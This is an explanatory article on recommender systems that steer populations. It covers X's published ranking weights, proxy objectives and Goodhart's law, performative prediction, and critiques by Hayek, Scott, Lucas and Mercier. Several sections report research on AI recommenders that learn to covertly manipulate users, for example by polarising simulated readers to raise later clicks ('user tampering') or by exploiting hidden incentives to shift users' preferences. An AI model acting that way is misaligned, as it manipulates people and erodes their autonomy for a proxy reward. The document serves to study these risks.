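# AI systems that steer populations: optimising for behaviour, and how proxy objectives distort the result

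## What it means to optimise a population's behaviour

Optimising a population's behaviour, or steering it, means repeatedly choosing what large numbers of people see, hear, pay or are allowed to do, based on measured results, so that more of them act in a desired way. Examples include a news feed that picks posts for each reader, a chatbot whose developer tunes it on users' approval, and a government scheme that gives each citizen a compliance score for following rules and rewards or penalises them based on it.

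Advertisers and tax offices steered people long before computers, but slowly and mostly with one message for everybody. A recommender, which is software that selects and ranks the items each user sees, makes a new choice for each person at every visit and records how they respond within seconds.

A system that optimises a population's behaviour repeats four steps: it records what people do, chooses an action for each person, records the response, and adjusts the rule it uses to choose. The idea is older than machine learning. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, draw on cybernetics and control theory to describe a control loop as sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated until the system reaches its goal. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to get there, and define control as the ability to set attainable goals and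 reliably achieve them. By that definition, a company that wanted loyal readers and got compulsive ones has lost some control, even if its loop ran without a fault.

### One cycle of a feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, so outsiders can inspect a single cycle. But X held back the systems that use its language model Grok to predict rule-breaking posts, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

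According to the description that X (2026) published with the code, when a reader opens the app, the system first fetches a record of what she has liked, replied to and reposted, and whom she follows. It then gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and others from strangers. It finds the strangers' posts by comparing a numerical summary of her with numerical summaries of posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts containing muted words and anything she has already seen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code and so a weaker source, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after ranking and 35 reach the screen.

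The ranking itself is simple to write down. A neural network estimates, for each post, the probability that this reader will take each of many possible actions. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The table below applies four of them to two posts, using probabilities invented for illustration. Post A is a travel writer's holiday photograph, and post B is a provocation about local politics. The reader follows both authors, and neither follows her back.

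| Reader's action | Weight | Chance, post A | Chance, post B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.03% | −0.023 | −0.070 |
| Score | | | | 0.097 | 0.170 |

Post B ranks higher, although she is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. If B came from a stranger, X would multiply its score by 0.75, giving about 0.127, and B would still rank higher.

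When the code came out, people divided 234, the size of the weight on reports, by 0.5, the weight on likes, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov notes that X's developers added a correction the next day, explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of reports already made. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would barely affect the score.

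The reader sees post B near the top and writes an angry reply. The reply joins the history that her next request will fetch, and the network learns from responses like hers. The parts of this cycle have standard names. The *action* is what the system does, here showing an ordered list of posts. The *policy* is the rule that turns the system's data about her into that list. The *reward* is the number the policy is meant to raise, here a weighted sum of her responses. That sum mostly counts *engagement*, the measured use of a service, such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. Engagement is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the *intended outcome*, which is what the owner or the public wants. The owner might want a reader who still trusts the service in five years, and the public might want a reader who knows more than she did that morning, but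 none of the four weighted responses in the table measures either.

The last step is adjustment. Retraining updates the predictions from new data without anyone making a specific decision, and staff also change the weights by hand. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 release that platforms change such weights frequently and that Twitter had already revised its file once. In July 2026, X began to favour posts from mutual followers, a change that Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, thought it should never have needed to make. Hutchinson interprets the rule as adding 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow the reader back, so it lifts only those friends' posts that the reader is likely to answer.

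Elon Musk, X's owner, announced another change in October. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents it as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. One new model predicts viewing time and another looks for posts that people read to the end. Viewing time is a proxy, as the older signals are. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that a heated argument can hold a reader as well as a useful explanation can, and that X has not disclosed how much either model will count. The announcement also does not establish that X is dropping the older signals.

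### Myopic and long-horizon training

The network in X's feed learns by *supervised prediction*. Its developers give it records of how readers responded to past posts and adjust it until its forecasts match those responses. A separate rule then uses these forecasts to choose what to show. *Reinforcement learning* instead trains a system to make the choices itself. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that increase the reward.

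A different question is how far ahead the training looks. A *myopic* system learns only from the immediate result of each action. If $x_t$ is what the system knows about a person at time $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that time, it picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid x_t, a\,]$$

A *long-horizon* system learns from the sum of many results, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

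$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The important difference is that today's action can change the person who turns up tomorrow. The second formula gives credit for that change, and the first gives none.

A system can show a user one of two videos. She will click the first with probability 0.30, and afterwards she will still click one video a day with probability 0.25. She will click the second with probability only 0.20, but seeing it raises her daily probability to 0.30 for the next ten days. A myopic system shows the first. A long-horizon system with no discounting compares 0.30 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.8 expected clicks with 0.20 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.2, and shows the second. The total is the same whether the second video led her to a language course she is glad to have found or to a series that keeps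 her anxious. If the system has changed what she wants, the change is a *preference shift*, and long-horizon training can reward such a shift even if nobody asked for it.

A system's learning method does not determine its time horizon, though people often confuse the two. Reinforcement learning can optimise for immediate rewards alone, and a supervised model can predict distant outcomes. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a method for Pinterest, the image-sharing site, that ranks items by the predicted chance that a user will save them and later come back to them. The goal is return visits to the site, and saved items that users revisit are a proxy the system can learn from sooner.

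The older approach is to optimise for short-term engagement. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says it is common in the industry to show the item predicted most likely to get a brief engagement. The same paper describes work at Spotify that added a second model to forecast how strong a listener's habit with an item will become over the following months. A system can also optimise for engagement over a single visit, which falls between these two timescales. *RecoMind* (2025) presents a method for moving an existing supervised recommender to reinforcement learning, a change it describes as costly and risky, and reports significant gains in engagement within sessions from a live test on a video platform.

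It is less clear how much a system gains from optimising over a longer period. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compared supervised and reinforcement learning on the same task. Supervised models were slightly better at retrieving the items users went on to choose, while the reinforcement learner had the highest estimated reward over a whole session. Those estimates came from logged data and a model of user feedback, so an error in that model would affect the result. In both of these studies, "long-term" means only until the end of a session.

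### Why a crowd is easier to forecast than a person

None of these systems forecasts an individual well, but they may not need to. In *What worries me about AI*, an essay arguing that feeds can steer people, Chollet says that large groups can be more predictable than individuals because aggregation erases randomness. This is true in some cases but not all.

If each of 10,000 readers independently has a 10% chance of replying to a post, the best forecast for any one reader is "no reply", which is wrong for everyone who does reply. The forecast for the whole group is 1,000 replies, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 30$, so roughly 95% of the time the total will fall between about 940 and 1,060. With a million readers, the typical error shrinks from 3% of the expected total to 0.3%, because individual variations largely cancel out.

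Now let something touch everybody at once. On half of all evenings there is a football match and each reader's chance of replying drops to 5%; on the other half it is 15%. The average is still 10%, but the forecast of 1,000 now misses by about 500 every evening, and a larger crowd does not help. In general, if each person's behaviour has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two people's behaviour has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the crowd's average is

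$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho\right)$$

Only the first term vanishes as $n$ grows. In the football example $\rho$ is less than 0.03, so two readers compared side by side would look almost unrelated. But the small part they share is enough to raise the error from 30 to 500.

A platform can avoid much of this problem by running an experiment. It randomly assigns readers to one of two rankings on the same evening. The match affects both groups, so most of its effect cancels out when they are compared. With a million readers in each group, a rise in replies from 10.0% to 10.2% is nearly five times the standard error. The platform then knows that the new ranking increases replies, but not which readers it influenced or why. The experiment doesn't protect against later changes that affect both groups, such as the whole population learning to distrust the feed.

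### Three senses of "understanding"

Whether this counts as steering people without understanding them depends on what understanding means. X says its ranking network works by "understanding your engagement history", and in one sense it does. The network is a *predictive model*, which forecasts what people will do after each of the system's actions without explaining why. For example, it can accurately estimate a 4% chance of an angry reply.

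A *causal model of minds* represents the beliefs and desires that produce behaviour, in a form that somebody could use to plan interventions. For example, it might represent a reader's belief that the council lied about the parking scheme as the cause of her replies. Somebody using the model could then infer that a link to the minutes might calm her, even if no feed had ever shown one. Such a model is useful mainly for untried actions and changed circumstances, where past responses are a poor guide.

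The remaining sense is a grasp of what is good for people, such as whether the evening's quarrel was worth her time, by her own standards or anyone else's. Someone can easily have one kind of understanding without the others. A confidence trickster may have an excellent model of his victim's mind and no concern for her good, while an old friend who knows what would be good for her may be very bad at guessing what she will do next.

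Much of the argument over whether a system can steer people without understanding them comes from using "understanding" in different senses. If it means prediction, the claim that steering works without understanding is close to false, since even crude trial and error has to learn which actions get which responses. If it means having a model of minds, the claim is an empirical question. If it means knowing what is good for people, a system can plainly change a metric without it, and the concern becomes what happens to everything the metric leaves out.

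### Two laws and four views

The worry that optimising a proxy distorts the result has a history outside computing. Goodhart's law, from the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell's work in the 1970s on evaluating social programmes, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. A *Goodhart failure* is a case in which optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link with the intended outcome.

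Because X has published its ranking weights, an author can learn that a copied link carries a weight of 20, and so has a reason to beg readers to copy links. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned of such gaming when Twitter first released its code. X has tried to prevent one form of it. According to Antipov, a report affects ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, so a group that passes around a link and reports the post together should have little effect.

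The field divides into four views. The first is that a system can steer people effectively by measuring their responses and keeping whatever works, without any account of how they think. The second is that people vary too much, and adapt too quickly once somebody tries to steer them, for such control to reach far or last long. The third is that the optimiser is powerful but will meet its measured target without achieving the purpose behind it. The fourth is that a group can use the same methods to reach a goal its members endorse, provided they have a real say in what the system optimises.

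## The case that people can be steered without being understood

The first view is that a system needs little to change what people do. Chollet's March 2018 essay *What worries me about AI* reduces the requirements to perception and action. It argues that a social network that both observes people and chooses what they see can treat their behaviour as an optimisation problem. Chollet assumes that the network has an accurate profile of each user, so his argument still relies on prediction, though not on understanding.

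Psychologists had a version of this idea long before there were social media feeds. The American behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that an animal's history of rewards was enough to explain and control its behaviour, without appeal to beliefs or desires. An experimenter can teach a pigeon to turn in circles by giving it grain whenever it moves the right way, without any theory of what the pigeon thinks. Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of the large platforms, makes the related claim that their business is indifferent to the meaning of what people post and read. X's ranking formula fits that description, since it gives a reply the same weight whether it thanks the author or insults him.

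### Choosing a headline

Suppose a news site has three headlines for one article and shows each to 10,000 readers picked at random. The first gets 200 clicks, the second 240 and the third 310, which makes click rates of 2.0%, 2.4% and 3.1%. The standard error of the gap between the best two is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.031 \times 0.969 + 0.024 \times 0.976}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0023$$

The gap is 0.007, about three standard errors. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size, so the site can switch to the third headline with some confidence. Over the next million readers it can expect about 31,000 clicks, against 25,000 if it had picked a headline at random. The site lost about 180 clicks during the test by showing the two weaker headlines.

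The system that ran the test had no information about readers except whether they clicked. It would have found the winner just as well if the headlines had been in a language that nobody at the site could read. But whoever wrote the three headlines probably had a fair idea of what makes readers curious. Trial and error can replace an understanding of readers only when there are enough candidates to try. This limits a newspaper with one sub-editor much more than a feed that draws on posts from millions of people.

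### Changing the reader

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximise clicks can do better by changing its readers' preferences, rather than taking them as given, as a headline test does. The system can more easily supply a reader with items she will click if her preferences become more predictable, and Russell thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he described such a system as having no representation of a human being, only a click history for each person, perhaps the last hundred or thousand items it showed her and whether she clicked on them.

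For this argument to work, the changed reader must not only be predictable but also click more often on the best item the system can offer her. Predictability alone is not enough, because a reader who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but of no use to a click maximiser.

An invented example has that property. Moderate items earn 0.5 clicks a round from a certain user. Extreme items earn only 0.2, but each time the system shows her one there is a 25% chance that it converts her, and from then on extreme items earn 0.8. A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.2 and goes on showing moderate items. A system that shows only extreme items can expect the following number of clicks in round $k$:

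$$0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.75^{\,k-1}$$

Here $0.75^{\,k-1}$ is the chance that the user is still unconverted when the round begins.

| Round | Moderate items only: total so far | Extreme items only: this round | Extreme items only: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.69 | 3.52 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.80 | 13.61 |

The extreme items get fewer total clicks for the first six rounds but finish 36% ahead. By then the system has almost certainly converted her. Long-horizon training can find this policy from click records alone, without anyone telling the system what an extremist is. The gain depends on how often converted users click. If their click rate were below about 0.56, converting them would not increase total clicks within 20 rounds, and the same training would not lead the system to do it.

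In the same interview, Russell expected future algorithms that do represent minds and their weaknesses to be much more effective at steering people, and so expected better AI to lead to worse outcomes.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, turned Russell's worry into a definition and tested it in a simulation. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The paper represents whatever differs between the two with a hidden variable, $\theta$, which the system neither observes nor models.

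Recommendations can still change $\theta$, and $\theta$ affects later clicks. That gives the system an indirect route to reward:

$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \theta \rightarrow \text{later clicks} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

User tampering is *learnable*, in their terms, if the system can influence $\theta$ and would gain expected reward by doing so. Learnable tampering may never happen, because training can miss the opportunity. A system *exploits* user tampering if its learned policy $\pi$ differs somewhere from the policy $\pi'$ that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users later want:

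$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s) \quad \text{for some state } s$$

The extreme-items example meets this second definition. If showing extreme items could never convert anyone, even a long-horizon system would stick to moderate items, because they yield 0.5 per round rather than 0.2.

In the simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 articles, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each simulated user was a set of three click probabilities, one per source. A "strong left" user began at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule of change, loosely based on research on polarisation. Showing partisan users an article from the other side tended to raise their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a ceiling of 0.75. The recommender's only inputs were six counts, the number of articles shown and the number clicked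 for each source. It learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, and the users' responses revealed which side they were on. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which hardened their views. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which they clicked. With right-wing users, the pattern was the same with the sides reversed. The rule for how preferences change did not affect the centrist user, who got recommendations that matched his original tastes. The same three phases appeared with simulated users who were not part of the recommender's training.

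The system learned this elaborate strategy from just six counts, but a crude policy got a similar reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept producing the tampering policy even though one that polarised users only by chance did about as well. The similar reward also means that tampering brought little advantage, even in a world designed to make it possible.

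### Incentives that nobody meant to create

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that myopic training, which ignores later clicks, can fail to prevent tampering even if nobody changes the reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users want or by changing who uses it, for example by driving moderates away. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

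Their clearest test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the current reward should defect every time, and ordinary learners almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each still trained on immediate reward, but those that had cooperated earlier could now earn more, so they scored higher and avoided being overwritten.

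A learner could even fail the test without any selection. In three of five runs, a version of Q-learning that gave no weight to the future cooperated 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated after having just cooperated, which made cooperation appear to earn more than it did.

The team also built a toy news feed. Showing an article raised a user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The team measured success by how accurately the recommender predicted which article a user would click. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users drift faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and among weaker learners it caused less.

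Companies already run something like this outer round of selection. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that repeated retraining and retuning might push a system towards whatever long-term strategy most increases profits, even if every version optimises a short-term measure. If X's staff change a ranking weight and keep the change because people return more often, they are selecting for return visits, whatever the network learns.

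### What simulated users cannot show

In both sets of experiments, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift in their feed is built into the simulation, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. The results therefore show only that, if people's preferences respond to recommendations in a way that raises later reward, ordinary training methods can find and use that response. Running more simulations would not show how strongly real people respond.

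The simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study have no friends, never get bored and cannot close the app. The recommender also has an easy task, with three possible actions and an algorithm chosen because it provably converges on the best policy. The deep-learning versions that companies use have no such guarantee. A real system might miss a strategy that is rewarded only after a long run of unpopular recommendations, particularly if many other things are changing users' minds at the same time.

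Russell is more cautious in conversation than in print about what has happened on real feeds. The book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of click maximisers. In the interview he calls the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and complains that the platforms keep the decisive records to themselves. He also says that algorithms have learned to manipulate people, but attributes this finding to mathematical models he and his colleagues built.

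Carroll and colleagues offer some evidence from real services, though of a weaker effect. Angry posts and clickbait spread as one would expect if recommenders had learned that such posts attract engagement, and companies have had to deliberately demote them. But people may also spread them for their own reasons, and a system can favour clickbait without changing anyone's preferences.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

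If a feed raised its click rate by hardening someone's politics, "manipulation" might not be the right word, since nobody may have intended it. Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation on four points: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm.

On one view, covertness separates manipulation from persuasion. A person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes reasons a person can consciously evaluate from influence that hides its purpose or exploits weaknesses in her judgement. Harm is harder to define, because anyone who wants to penalise a system for shifting preferences has to say which shifts are bad, and people's answers will differ with their politics.

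Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, even when the manipulator is human. Some define manipulation as intentional influence. Others think it is enough to pursue an aim while being reckless about the means, as a company does when it tells a system to raise clicks without asking how. For machines, Carroll and colleagues propose a definition of intent that does not depend on consciousness. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same definition to separate systematic manipulation from accidents.

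If the definition doesn't require intent, it includes a system that does something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions at random. But requiring intent means a regulator has to prove something that researchers don't yet agree how to measure.

Carroll and colleagues describe one promising test, which is whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition is nearly the same, comparing the learned policy with the one that would have emerged if recommendations could not change people. Their simulated recommender met that definition while tracking six counts. By this standard, a system can intend to change people without explicitly representing what they believe or want, although some theorems suggest that a good enough controller must contain a model of some kind. The comparison is easy in a simulation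 but very hard on a live feed, because no company has a second population of users whom recommendations cannot affect.

Designers are still responsible for what their systems do, as Carroll and colleagues say explicitly. Financial law already offers two approaches to intent: market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A rule like the British one could apply to a recommender even if its owner never wanted to change anyone's mind.

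## The case that people are too hard to model and too quick to adapt

Sceptics of steering can accept nearly everything about the headline test and still doubt that such successes add up to control of a population. Their arguments, which predate online feeds, are that no central body has the facts that determine what people will do, that people change their habits once somebody starts to exploit them, and that people are choosy about whom they believe.

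### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner can never collect the facts that a good economic plan needs, many of which concern a particular time and place. For example, a shipper who fills half-empty tramp steamers has to know which ship has room this week. Statistics leave out such facts because compiling them means treating different things as alike, and the ignored differences may be the ones that matter.

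Hayek also thought that economic totals are steady because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in the moment another fails to deliver. He doubted that the steadiness comes from random variations cancelling out, as they do among independent readers of a feed. A planner who overlooks these adjustments may issue orders that prevent them, and so destroy the regularity that the plan relied on.

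But Hayek's own solution supports the other side, because prices change the behaviour of a great many people without a model of any of them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. A feed is a little like a market, since each reader decides whether to click using what she alone knows about her evening. But a click is a much poorer signal than a purchase, because the reader gives up almost nothing to make it. If she stops opening football stories, her clicks don't show whether she is bored with football or has lost the father she used to watch it with.

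If Hayek's argument is right, steering should work best on choices that a system can test and record thousands of times a day, and worst on outcomes that depend on unrecorded circumstances. More data of the same kind should help less and less. Chatbots may weaken the argument, because people type into them many of the details that statistics leave out.

The American political scientist James C. Scott studied states that acted on a simplified picture of their societies. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes how officials made societies "legible", meaning easy to count and administer from a distance. Scott calls the premodern state partially blind because it knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or even identity. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land surveys helped the state learn more about them.

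Scott's main parable is about German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce to maximise timber. The first planting did very well. Output fell by 20–30% in the second, according to *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, a summary of the book. The foresters had cleared away the fungi, insects and other plants that the trees depended on, none of which appeared in the timber accounts.

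Scott's foresters didn't need to understand the old forest, because they replaced it with one that was easier to manage. Russell's click maximiser similarly makes its readers more predictable. So being hard to model doesn't protect people from a system that can make them easier to model. If Scott is right, such a system will succeed at first and then cause losses in whatever it failed to record, so a trial that ends too soon will show only the success.

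### Regularities that fail when someone uses them

France once taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, which was easier than measuring the houses. In Scott's account, people responded by building houses with fewer openings. The number of openings had been a fair guide to the size of a house until the tax gave people a reason to build fewer.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas turned this kind of problem into a general objection, now called the Lucas critique. Economists at the time fitted equations to past data and used them to simulate new policies. Some of these models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas replied that the equations summarised decisions people had made while expecting certain policies. A new policy would change people's expectations and therefore their decisions,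 so the equations would change too.

One of his examples concerns household spending. In a theory he takes from Milton Friedman, households spend a fraction $k$ of their permanent income, the steady income they expect over the long run, and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who compares spending with current income will then find that each extra dollar goes with extra spending of

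$$k \times \frac{\text{Var(permanent income)}}{\text{Var(permanent income)} + \text{Var(temporary income)}}$$

If $k$ is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the answer is 45 cents. Suppose a government gives every household $100. If households know the payment will recur every year, they spend about $90 of it. If they know it will never recur, they spend almost nothing. The equation forecasts $45 in both cases, however much past data the economist used.

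Lucas accepted that such equations forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept correcting them, for example by lowering the next forecast if recent ones had been too high. But he denied that this success was evidence about policies nobody had tried. His objection doesn't apply to a platform that slightly changes one ranking weight and watches the result for a week, but it does apply if the platform uses the same data to predict what would happen under a completely different feed.

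### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem under the name *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a customer more because it thinks she may default, which makes her more likely to default. They write $\theta$ for the settings of a model and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people generate once somebody deploys that model. If $\ell$ is the model's prediction error on a case $Z$, each round of retraining chooses

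$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,]$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it causes gives back the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,]$$

Two invented cases, built on examples in the paper, show when retraining settles and when it does not. In the first, a music app displays the chance that fans of a band will finish its new album. 65% of fans finish when the app displays 50%, and each extra 10 points displayed raises that share by 2.5 points, because some fans keep listening on the app's recommendation. In the second, a traffic app forecasts what share of drivers will use a bridge. If the forecast is above half, everyone avoids the bridge, and if it is below half, everyone takes it. After each round, each app replaces its forecast with the share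 it just observed.

| Round | Album: forecast | Album: result | Bridge: forecast | Bridge: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 65% | 68.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 68.8% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 69.7% | 69.9% | 100% | 0% |

The music app's forecast settles at 70%, which matches the result. The traffic app's forecast is as wrong as possible every day, and retraining never improves it.

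Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error function, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope can change. For the squared error of a single forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so people's behaviour has to move by less than the forecast does. The album's fans move by a quarter as much, so the remaining gap shrinks to a quarter of its size in each round. On the bridge, a change in the forecast from 49% to 51% reverses everybody's behaviour. The paper also simulates a bank whose loan applicants alter their records to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change their records only a little, but did not settle when they could change them a lot.

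A stable forecast can have a larger error than an unstable one. At 70%, the music app's average squared error is 0.21. If it displayed 80% instead, 72.5% of fans would finish and the error would fall to 0.205. The forecast would be too high, but it would push fans towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An app that minimised error while accounting for its own influence would therefore exaggerate, so Russell's worry applies even to a system that is not optimising for clicks.

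Accuracy is also weak evidence that the system has done any good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, even when the forecaster's error is as large as possible. For example, a 50% turnout forecast that leaves every voter undecided about voting is as well calibrated as a 100% forecast that leads them all to vote.

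### How far retraining can keep up

The usual reply to these arguments is that modern platforms retrain continually, so when people adapt, the next version learns from their new behaviour. The theorem supports this reply when reactions are mild, but it assumes that $D(\theta)$ stays fixed, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption fails when people remember the previous deployment or have grown tired of the trick.

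A company also has to deploy a model to learn how people will react to it, however often it updates the model in private. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes updating a model, which doesn't affect people's behaviour, from deploying it, which changes the data.

A platform can also forecast behaviour accurately and still lose influence over it. It may know precisely how few people still respond to its notifications, but to keep moving them it needs new methods, and how much those achieve depends on how quickly each method loses its effect. Suppose a platform finds one new trick a month, each of which initially raises time spent by 2% and then loses half its effect every month. The total gain levels off at about 4%. If the tricks lose half their effect every week, it levels off at little more than 2%.

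Adaptation may limit steering without ending it. If the argument is right, an effect will shrink after the operator begins to rely on it, and will shrink faster where people can see the rule and gain by getting around it. Tests that run for a few days can't show this. Better evidence would come from keeping a group of users on the old system for months or years.

### People choose whom to believe

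The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that the public is not gullible. He says people judge claims through mechanisms of "open vigilance", using cues such as whether a claim fits what they already know and whether the speaker deserves trust. These mechanisms let people change their minds when given good evidence and help protect them from harmful beliefs. Mercier points to failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. He treats people's acceptance of quack medicine or wild rumours as an occasional failure of mechanisms that mostly work.

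*Book Review: Not Born Yesterday by Hugo Mercier*, on the site Traditions of Conflict, agrees that people are discriminating about what they believe but questions whether this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Mercier's argument has a further gap when applied to feeds, because vigilance protects beliefs, and a feed can change what people do without convincing them of anything. For example, a man may distrust every account he follows and still spend three hours a night reading their posts.

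Even where Mercier is right that average effects are small, they can matter in a large population. In an election with 10 million voters, a candidate who leads by 50.2% to 49.8% is ahead by 40,000 votes. If a feed persuades 30,000 of that candidate's supporters to switch, the other candidate wins by 20,000 votes, although the feed changed only 0.3% of votes. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would almost certainly miss an effect of that size. Detecting it reliably would take more than 400,000 people in each group.

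This arithmetic works only if the small effects point the same way. If a feed moves 30,000 people in each direction, the election result stays the same. Rival campaigns also work to cancel each other's gains, so a small effect in an experiment with one message does not predict the final vote.

Mercier's argument predicts that opinions will change little on questions where people have firm views or much at stake, and more where they know little or already lean towards the message. It gives no reason to expect that time spent or other habits will be as hard to change as opinions. A finding that a feed increases the time people spend on it without changing their political views would fit the argument well.

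### Autocrats who learn from frightened people

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace dispute the belief, popularised by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that machine learning will let dictators discover what their subjects want and use that knowledge to manipulate them. They point out that algorithms struggle even to get people to buy one of two nearly identical products rather than the other, and expect deeply held beliefs to be harder still to shift.

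They also think an autocrat is likely to fool himself. Suppose police search for dissidents with a model that learns from arrest records. The model sends police to the groups they already suspect, they make more arrests there, and the new records appear to confirm the suspicion. Democracies have the same problem, but their citizens can protest, publish and vote. An autocrat has silenced the people who might have told him the model was wrong, and his officials' careers depend on reporting good numbers.

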